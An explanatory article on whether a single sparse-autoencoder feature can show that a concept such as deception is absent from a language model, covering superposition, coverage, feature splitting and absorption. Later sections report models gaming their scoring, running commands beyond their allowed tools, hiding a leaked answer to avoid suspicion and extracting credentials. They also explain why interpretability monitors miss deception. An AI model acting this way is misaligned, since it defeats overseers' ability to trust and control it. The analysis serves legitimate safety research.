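# Does a single sparse-autoencoder feature capture the whole of a safety-relevant concept?

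## What is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and when would it cover a whole concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs that activity from a handful of active units out of thousands or millions. Each unit is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, for errors in code, and for deception and power-seeking. If a deception feature stays inactive while a model works, that may be a sign that no deception took place, but how reliable a sign it is depends on how much of deception the feature detects.

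*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the safety objective. A statement about a model's internals, such as "the deception feature never activated during testing", would be a low-level claim supporting the broader claim that the model did not deceive its testers.

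### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. Some papers also use "activation" for how strongly a single feature fires, which is called "activity" here to avoid confusion.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Findings like this led many researchers to study directions in activation space instead of single neurons.

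The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in a model's activation space. The more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction, so the dot product of the two measures the concept's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a classic example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

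The hypothesis comes in a strong form, in which every concept has such a direction, and a weak form, in which only some do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds good support for the weak form and plenty of counterexamples to the strong one. The names of weekdays are a simple counterexample. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which these names form a cycle across a cluster of features in GPT-2. A cycle needs at least two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the whole cycle.

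A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly has to represent far more than n concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the number of these that fit grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap slightly, they interfere: when one concept is present, others appear faintly present too. If few concepts are present at a time, the interference stays small enough to filter out.

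Elhage and colleagues produced this in a tiny network that had to represent five inputs of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the inputs were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each input was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an even smaller example, with three colours represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). If all three can mix freely, different colours can land on the same point. For example, a dark red (red at 1/3 and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3). If at most two can be present at once, each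 point corresponds to only one mix. An SAE relies on the same restriction to estimate which few things produced an activation.

It is unsettled whether large models work this way. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and note that SAE-like methods can find readable features even without it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its standard examples of mixed neurons, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative responses are treated separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published a month later, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If these results hold up, the main reason for building SAEs weakens. The problem of coverage would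 remain, because a neuron with one clear function can miss instances of a concept just as a feature can.

### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x with n numbers and an SAE with m features, Leask and colleagues write them as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc with m rows and n columns, adds a bias to each entry, and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The result f is a list of m activity levels, one per feature, and a feature is active when its level is above zero. The decoder multiplies each level by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and sums the results. This sum, x̂, is the rebuilt activation, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Each feature has an encoder row that governs when it is active and a decoder column that determines what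 it contributes to x̂, and the two can point in different directions.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases over a very large sample of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues) to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features fire or as they fire more strongly. λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, with a higher λ favoring sparsity.

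L0 is the average number of features active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The dictionary is the full set of features, and its size, m, is also called its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so its nominal size overstates how many features are in use.

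The main SAE variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU SAEs set negative entries to zero and penalise the sum of the activity levels (an L1 penalty), which silences weak features but also shrinks the strong ones.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.
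- JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, learn a threshold for each feature, pass values above it unchanged and set everything else to zero.

The meaning of a zero activation depends on the SAE variant. In a TopK SAE, a feature can get a high score from the encoder and still have an activation of zero because k other features scored higher on the same token.

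### One activation by hand

The three colours make a dictionary small enough to work through. Take a layer with two numbers per token and a ReLU SAE with three features whose directions are red, green and blue. Let the encoder's rows equal those directions, set each encoder bias to −0.2, and leave the decoder bias at zero. The activation x = (2, 0.5) then gives:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | After the bias | Activity after ReLU |
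|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.57 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.43 | −1.63 | 0 |

One feature is active on this token. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0), which recovers most of the input's first number and none of its second. The reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. An L1 sparsity penalty with λ = 0.1 adds 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, for a total loss of 0.47.

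An activation that contains red and green, each at strength 1, is the point (0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with red is only 0.5, because green points partly away from red and cancels half of it. The same happens to green. After the bias, each feature reads 0.3, although the true strength is 1. If the biases were −0.6, both features would read zero, while red alone at the same strength would still read 0.4. So interference alone can reduce a feature to zero even when its concept is fully present.

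### Features and concepts

A feature is a part of one trained SAE, while a concept is a property people care about, such as deception, whether or not any feature matches it. The SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features. The loss has no term for concepts, so a feature that matches one is a by-product of training.

One feature would cover a whole concept if the model represented every instance of the concept along a single direction, the SAE had learned that direction, and the encoder's score cleared the threshold for every instance. The model doesn't represent the weekdays along a single direction, and the encoder's score doesn't clear the threshold in the red-and-green activation.

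Controlling a model with a direction does not show that the direction captures the whole concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers found one direction that steers a model towards or away from declining requests. There may be other structures that also matter for refusal and that no one has found.

The concept also needs to be defined carefully. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that fires on stories about con men could reasonably be labelled "deception", but a safety argument needs a feature that fires when the model itself deceives. Testing a feature on stories would not show whether it does that.

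### Precision, recall and probes

In classification, precision is the share of a detector's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of a concept's instances on which the detector fires. When a safety argument relies on one particular feature (the tracked feature), that feature's recall is its coverage of the concept. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both P and R are high.

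Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages are deceptive, and a feature fires on 85 passages, 80 of them deceptive. Its precision is 80/85, or 94%, its coverage is 80/100, or 80%, and its F1 score is 86%. Now suppose a second feature fires on 17 passages, 16 of them deceptive. Its precision is also 94%, but its coverage is 16%. Someone who checked only the passages where the features fired would see the same precision for both and miss the difference in coverage.

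Inactivity in the first feature is much stronger evidence that a passage is not deceptive than inactivity in the second. Deceptive passages make up 10% of the whole set but about 2% of the 915 passages where the first feature is inactive, so its inactivity is informative, though not conclusive. They still make up 8.5% of the 983 passages where the second feature is inactive.

Researchers usually name features based on the passages that activate them. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 inputs that activate each feature most, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade activating passages from 0 to 3 on how well they fit a proposed description. They call this specificity, which is essentially precision. They also changed features' activity levels and watched the model's output. This shows that a feature has an effect, but neither test shows what the feature misses.

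The resulting labels tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues recount a case from earlier work in which a feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "stop" earned a high score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which about half of a subset of features had near-perfect descriptions and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees. Both works score the description as a predictor of the feature, so a description that is too broad has high recall and low precision. If someone instead uses the feature to detect what its label names, precision is high but recall is low, because the feature fires on only some of those cases.

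*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures what features miss without using labels. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages that activate it, had a language model write ten new ones with the same properties, and counted how many of the new passages made the feature fire. In an SAE with a million features on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages do not explain these misses, because human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

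Six per cent is a modest failure rate, but this is a lenient test of whether a feature covers a whole concept. It draws its new passages from the feature's own examples, so a deception feature that fires only on lies in spy novels would be tested on ten more lies from spy novels and could easily pass. Tian and colleagues also left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, which could well include a feature for a rare and serious kind of misbehaviour.

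Measuring how much of a concept a feature covers requires examples of the concept labeled independently of the feature. The same labels can be used to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and classifies the concept as present when the sum passes a threshold. The probe provides a benchmark for how much a weighted sum over the whole activation can recover. Barez and colleagues consider probes and other supervised methods more direct than SAEs when the concept is already known.

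A k-sparse probe is a linear probe limited to k features of an SAE. At k = 1, it tests how well the best single feature predicts the concept. If accuracy rises as k grows, the extra features carry information about the concept that the first one lacks. Gao and colleagues ran the k = 1 version on 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, and recorded the best feature for each. Their probe uses the encoder's score before σ sets anything to zero, and it fits its own threshold. A feature can therefore do well on this test even if its activation is zero on many of the examples that the probe classifies correctly.

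## Why would anyone take a silent feature as evidence that a concept is absent?

The practice grew out of a more ambitious proposal to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues made it in 2022, towards the end of their work on superposition. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Testing cannot provide this, because tests only cover the inputs that someone thought to try. A complete list of features might, if features are the units of everything the model computes. A researcher with the full list could make claims about every feature, and so check whether any circuit (a group of features that the model's weights connect into one computation) produces deception. If no such circuit exists, none will appear on an untried input either. Elhage and colleagues also hoped that a full list would reveal dangers nobody had thought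 to look for.

Superposition makes it hard to list all of a network's features. If each neuron carried one feature, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons. When features outnumber neurons, researchers have to recover the feature directions after training, and it is hard to know how many there are to find. Elhage and colleagues also warned against relying on an account that works only on a narrow range of inputs, since a safety claim has to hold for every input the model will receive, including those unlike its training data.

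In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the goals of this research, Olah (2023) aimed for claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning is normally concerned with average performance over a range of inputs, but a claim containing "never" is about the worst case. A complete set of features would at least give researchers something to check item by item. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. It might be slightly easier if only deliberate failures matter, though it was very unclear how to define those.

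*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this hope enumerative safety and rates it as exciting but probably unachievable with current techniques. It also describes the more modest goal of reliably detecting that concepts related to deception or manipulation are present, which may be enough for some purposes. But a safety case would need high confidence, which the paper considers interpretability very far from providing.

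The enumeration argument depends on the list being complete and gives no special role to any single feature. Someone who watches only one feature therefore needs another reason to think that the concept cannot be present without that feature.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a complete list would support a "never" claim only if we also assume the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a model represents lies along some direction in activation space (the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis), and each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand by studying it on its own. If that is right, a large enough dictionary describes the model completely, and when no feature for a concept is active, the model is not using that concept.

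Some directions probably don't have a meaning of this kind. A computer program that repeats a step 20 times needs a counter to keep track of its progress, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. A language model could use a direction for a similar internal variable. Researchers who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to say what it was for, and might well leave it off a list of features relevant to deception even if the model used it to plan a lie.

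A more serious problem is that a system can act on something that no part of it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because that move led to better results on average in a long search through possible continuations, but the reason may not be written down anywhere in the program. Similarly, a bacterium behaves much as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, though no part of it represents that goal. Deception in a language model could work this way too. Suppose training has left a model with many separate habits of giving slightly misleading answers, each with its own trigger. Together, these habits could systematically mislead people without the model having any direction for "I am misleading someone". Even a complete inventory of the model's features would then omit the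 deception that the safety argument is supposed to rule out.

One reply builds on Olah's restriction to deliberate failures. To plan a lie, keep it consistent over a long conversation and hide it from a monitor, a model plausibly has to keep track of what is true and what it has said instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the related point, citing Christiano and Xu, that in theory the internal algorithms behind deceptive and honest behaviour should differ. These points are a good reason to expect planned deception to leave some trace in the activations, but a much weaker reason to expect that trace in one particular feature, because two algorithms can differ in dozens of features, or in how the same features connect.

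Another reply is to give up the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis and rely on the weak form. If some instances of deception have a direction and an SAE finds it, the resulting feature can help people catch those instances. The strong form is necessary only for a guarantee of absence. Templeton and colleagues took a cautious position of this sort. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model can name all of them. They also doubted whether "all the features" was even the right way to think about what a model contains.

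So the objection shows that a silent feature doesn't guarantee the concept is absent, but features can still be used as detectors. How well any given feature works as a detector is an empirical question.

### The deception features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues could not inspect millions of features one at a time, so they used prompts to search for relevant ones. Usually they gave the model a single prompt related to a concept, looked at the features that fired most strongly, and read descriptions of them written by a language model. Sometimes they used a set of prompts, kept the features that fired on all of them, and discarded any that also fired on contrasting prompts. This method is good at finding features that respond to a concept, but it can't establish that all of them have been found.

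The results included features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, biological weapons and scam emails, as well as a long list to do with deception and power. A selection from that list shows how finely the dictionaries divide the territory:

| What the feature responds to | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|
| People fooling, tricking or deceiving others | 34 million |
| People misleading others, or institutions misleading the public | 34 million |
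| People pretending to do things, or lying about what they have done | 34 million |
| People exposing their true goals after a triggering event | 34 million |
| Biding time or hiding strength until the right moment | 34 million |
| Expressions of desire to seize power | 34 million |
| World domination and supreme power | 34 million |
| Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | 1 million |
| Secrecy or discretion | 1 million |
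| Betrayal and double-crossing | 1 million |

None of these features is *the* deception feature. The descriptions of the first three overlap heavily, and all three come from the same dictionary. Anyone who bases a safety argument on tracking the first would have to explain why a model lying about its own work would activate that feature and not only the third.

The texts that activate these features most strongly are largely about people, and many read like film dialogue or online comments. The feature for exposing true goals, which Templeton and colleagues link to "treacherous turns" by AI systems, fires on a complaint that a company brings in advertising once it dominates its market, and on a remark that prosecutors need not keep their word after a confession. The feature for biding time fires on characters waiting for revenge. The same features might also fire on an AI system doing these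 things. Templeton and colleagues did find that features often respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it, though they called that observation very preliminary.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour, by clamping one to an artificial level and letting the model continue. With the secrecy feature at five times its observed maximum, the model used its scratchpad (a space for thinking out loud) to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. A model of this kind cannot do that, but by default it claimed it had. Just before this untrue answer, they noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

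The forgetting test is a small warning about choosing a feature by its label. It is one of the few cases in the work where the model itself produces a false statement, and nobody would have picked the informative feature in advance to track deception. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this and present it as an advantage of a method that does not require researchers to guess beforehand what a model represents.

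Besides distinguishing between knowing about lies and telling them, Templeton and colleagues gave several reasons for not reading much into these features. It would be surprising if the features were missing, since the training text is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots. Their existence should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. The work also does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. A feature's activity is ambiguous too. When asked innocuous questions about itself, the model activated a feature for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, but they point out that it might use such a feature when explaining that its training has made it harmless.

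A model trained on human writing will have features for deception, so an enumeration argument can't show that it is safe by showing that it has none. The argument has to concern when those features are active, which Templeton and colleagues call the more interesting question. They imagine a future claim that certain features must be active for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so that suppressing them provides high assurance that it will not.

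### How Anthropic's system cards use features

A system card is a developer's published report on a model, including the results of its safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among several interpretability methods it tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places its analyses of model internals in its section on how reliable the alignment assessment is, next to a check for deliberate underperformance.

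The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the method. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline then built pairs of contrasting examples for concepts including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and awareness of being tested. It used these pairs to find matching features. Anthropic recorded each feature's highest activity on each transcript from the later stages of training, and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

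In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched the file system for the files that would determine its score. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security fired while the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given.

In this procedure, reviewers read the transcripts with high feature readings, without having to assume that the rest are clean. Poor coverage is still a problem, because reviewers never see the transcripts that the features miss.

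Anthropic draws a conclusion from inactive features in one episode, which involved an earlier version of the model. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. When the model wrote the search, "no concerning features were active", which Anthropic takes to suggest that the search was an accident.

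The inference is reasonable, and it is more careful than one from a single feature because it fails only if a deliberate search would have left every concerning feature in the group inactive. The episode also provides a partial control. Features for cheating fired once the answer was on the screen, and features for avoiding suspicion fired during the cover-up, so the SAE could detect misconduct in this setting. However, nothing in the episode tests whether it would have detected a deliberately broad search. Anthropic's general finding is that features showing some awareness of wrongdoing are *often* active when the model does something it should not, so they may sometimes be inactive.

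Anthropic was more cautious about a second episode, in which the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Features for security risks and unsafe code fired, but they gave no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were wrong. Anthropic left the question open rather than concluding that the model did not know.

An experiment Anthropic ran on the same episode bears on the claim about weapons advice. Turning down the feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search less for credentials and go about the task by ordinary means, as one would expect if the behaviour depended on the feature. But turning the feature up also reduced the search, because the model began to refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the action and a negative judgement of it. If so, low activity in such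 a feature could mean either that the model is not considering the action or that it is considering it with little sense that anything is wrong.

### The form of the inference

None of these episodes turns on one feature's inactivity. To see what such an argument would need, let t be the tracked feature and D the set of inputs on which someone has checked it. The argument runs:

1. Feature t is inactive on every input in D.
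2. Whenever the concept is present, t is active.
3. So the concept is absent from every input in D.

The reasoning is valid, so its conclusion holds if both premises are true. Anyone with access to the model and the SAE can check the first, the inactivity claim, by running the inputs and reading the feature's activations. The second, the coverage premise, means that the feature's coverage of the concept is 100%, both on D and on the examples researchers used to study it.

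People often leave the coverage premise unstated because the feature's name seems to supply it. In "the deception feature never fired, so the model did not deceive anyone", the word "deception" suggests that the feature fires whenever there is deception. Researchers usually have evidence for the converse, specificity, which means that the concept is present whenever t is active. Specificity and premise 1 together imply nothing about D.

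One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates the difference between specificity and coverage. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar mistakes in C and Scheme, division by zero, and invalid inputs to functions, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. Although they checked it more thoroughly than most features are checked, they say they have not shown that it covers all such errors, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds. Their conclusion therefore does not justify inferring from the feature's inactivity that a program has no bugs.

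Treating a silent feature as evidence that a concept is absent assumes that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) explains that this premise is hard to test because unbiased examples of a concept are hard to produce. It tested its Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature fired strongly on each. Deception has no comparable source of examples, and the problem gets worse as concepts become more abstract. The premise can fail, since *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features with automatic deception labels failed activation tests in a study that induced models to lie.

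A less demanding version of the argument replaces "whenever" with a rate. Let r be the feature's coverage, and q the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature fires anyway. By Bayes' rule, finding the feature inactive on an input changes the odds that the concept is present as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − q)

If a feature rarely fires by mistake, q is close to zero and inactivity multiplies the odds by roughly 1 − r. This is why inactivity was much stronger evidence at 80% coverage than at 16% in the earlier example of deceptive passages. The relevant r is the coverage on inputs like those in D, which can be far lower than the coverage on stories about deception.

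### Where the concept can be when the feature reads zero

Some simple algebra shows what the coverage premise excludes. Suppose the model represents the concept along a direction c, a vector of length 1, so that c·x is the concept's strength in the activation x. Written out in full, the SAE's split of x into a reconstruction and an error is:

x = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec + error

Here f_i is the activity of feature i and d_i is its direction. Templeton and colleagues use the same split for steering: they change one feature's activity in the reconstruction and add the error back unaltered. Taking the dot product of both sides with c, and writing the tracked feature separately, gives:

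c·x = f_t(c·d_t) + Σ f_i(c·d_i) + c·b_dec + c·error

where the sum now runs over all the features other than t. If t is inactive, the first term is zero. The equation places no such limit on the others. With invented numbers, one activation might break down like this:

| Source | Activity | Overlap with c | Contribution to c·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked feature t | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Feature A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
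| Feature B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Decoder bias | – | – | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The tracked feature, the one whose direction is closest to c, has an activation of zero, but the concept is present at strength 1.0. Other features supply 0.7 of that, and the error supplies 0.3. A linear probe with direction c and a threshold of 0.5 would detect the concept. Someone who looked at every feature in the dictionary could recover the 0.7 but not the 0.3 in the error.

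Other features can contribute for several reasons. Feature A might be a narrower feature that carries the tracked feature's direction in its place, an effect called absorption. Or the concept might have no feature of its own at that layer. Olah describes image models in which one layer detects a dog's snout, fur and eyes, and only a later layer detects a dog's head. A probe for dog heads already works well at the earlier layer because those parts together predict a head. Olah warns that the probe's success can mislead researchers into thinking the layer has a dog-head feature. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the information is absent from that layer because no dog-head feature is active there.

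The error can also be substantial. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. The red-and-green activation from the three-colour example is an extreme case. With encoder biases of −0.6, the reconstruction is zero, so the activation's entire dot product with red (0.5) is in the error. With biases of −0.2, the red feature contributes 0.3, the green feature subtracts 0.15 because it points partly in the opposite direction, and the error contributes the remaining 0.35.

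To conclude from f_t = 0 that c·x is below some threshold, one therefore has to show that the remaining terms sum to less than that threshold on every input in D. This is possible if c is known, but anyone who knows c can compute c·x directly and doesn't need the tracked feature. The feature was attractive because it was available without the labelled examples needed to find c, and a test of the coverage premise would use those same examples.

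The equation holds for any vector c, whatever the model represents. Reading c·x as the amount of the concept present, however, assumes that the model represents the concept linearly. If the concept needs two or more dimensions, as the weekdays do, or if the model has it only tacitly, no single c will capture it, and the equation cannot show where the concept is. The equation also describes only one token at one layer. Templeton and colleagues studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they believe that many features in large models are spread across layers, so a concept only partly formed at the middle layer may be fully formed in a later layer that their SAEs don't cover.

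## How does one concept come to be spread over several features?

An SAE can learn to divide one concept among several features, each active on different instances of it. The best-known form is feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary.

### One feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in a one-layer model. Their clearest example is base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

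The researchers had already studied one of the three features in detail as a base64 detector, and they wondered why it did not fire on all base64 strings. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This distinction is useful because the model's tokenizer joins adjacent digits into one token, so a digit never follows a single-digit token. The third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text, which was not obvious until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three seemed to cover the same tokens as the original feature.

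The same thing happens in large models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The new features pointed in similar directions to the original but stood for more specific things.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model itself has clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary can only summarize each cluster. The finer features' different effects on the model's predictions support this. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning writing promotes "dataset" and "classifier". If the conjecture is right, splitting reveals distinctions that exist in the model. But the sparsity penalty can also cause splitting where no such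 distinction exists.

### How researchers detect a split

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used spelling to study splitting because the correct label for every token is known. They worked mainly with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 features, they found two features that matched the concept "starts with L". One fired on tokens starting with lower-case l and the other on those starting with capital L.

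To test for splitting, they use k-sparse probes. They train a linear probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep the k features with the largest weights. They then train a new probe on only those k features and measure its F1 score. If adding one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count a split. For L, the score jumped between k = 1 and k = 2, because each of the two features misses tokens that the other detects. For N, it hardly changed. They chose the threshold by inspecting such cases, where real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested, sparser SAEs split the letters more often.

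The test can only find parts of a concept that appear in the labelled examples. If every word in the list were in lower case, the capital-L feature would add nothing to the probe, and the test would show no split. This limitation matters little for spelling, where anyone can list every case, but it matters a great deal for deception, where listing every case is much harder.

### Why sparsity rewards splitting

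Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, explain the effect of sparsity with a toy model. An activation can contain a direction A, a direction B, both or neither. One SAE has a feature for each direction and uses both features when both directions are present. Another SAE has three features that never fire together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but their L0 differs:

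- with two features, L0 = p(A) + p(B)
- with three features, L0 = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)

If A and B ever occur together, the split has fewer active features on average, so a penalty on the number of active features favours it. An L1 penalty does too. If A and B are at right angles and each has length 1, their sum has length √2, so one combined feature adds about 1.41 to the penalty, while two separate features add 2.

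To see what this does to coverage, suppose A and B each appear on 10% of tokens and appear together on 5%:

| Dictionary | L0 | Best single feature for A | Its coverage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.20 | A | 100% |
| A only, B only, A and B | 0.15 | A only, or A and B | 50% |

If A were deception and B were money, the "A only" feature would fire on every deception except those about money. Its decoder direction would be exactly the direction for deception, and its strongest examples would all be deceptive, so a researcher would probably label it "deception". (When every B is also an A, this becomes absorption.)

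Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging an SAE by its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit its features' activity, instead of by L0. By this measure, a split is an improvement only if the combination is common enough. With the numbers above, recording which features are active takes 0.94 bits per token for the two-feature dictionary and 0.86 for the three-feature one, so the split is worthwhile. If A and B were independent, they would appear together on only 1% of tokens. The split would then take slightly more bits, 0.95 per token, but L0 would still fall from 0.20 to 0.19. A penalty on L0 therefore favours a feature for "A and B" even when the two are independent.

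One experiment compared SAEs that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned features that looked almost like whole digits from the training set. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. At the limit of sparsity, where L0 is 1, every distinct activation has its own feature, so each feature covers only one instance of a concept.

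### Why sparsity rewards composition

A large dictionary can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A blue square then activates two of them, so L0, the number of active features, is 2. A larger SAE might have nine features, one for each combination. These carry no more information than the six, but a blue square activates only one of them, so L0 falls to 1.

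The larger dictionary has no feature for blue. If all nine combinations of color and shape are equally common, the "blue square" feature covers a third of blue things and a third of squares. For ten kinds of deception and twenty subjects, an SAE needs 30 features if each kind and each subject has its own feature, and 200 if each combination does. Each of the 200 features would cover only 0.5% of deception if all the combinations were equally common.

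Leask and colleagues looked for composition in SAEs trained on GPT-2 by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, a technique they call SAE stitching. Some features in the larger dictionaries closely matched several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". With simple splitting, each narrower feature would match only one broad feature.

Such features can be broken down by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. In one experiment, the second SAE learned to rebuild each of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 decoder directions from an average of four of its own 2,304 features, called meta-features. The feature for Albert Einstein split into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system split into meta-features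 for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

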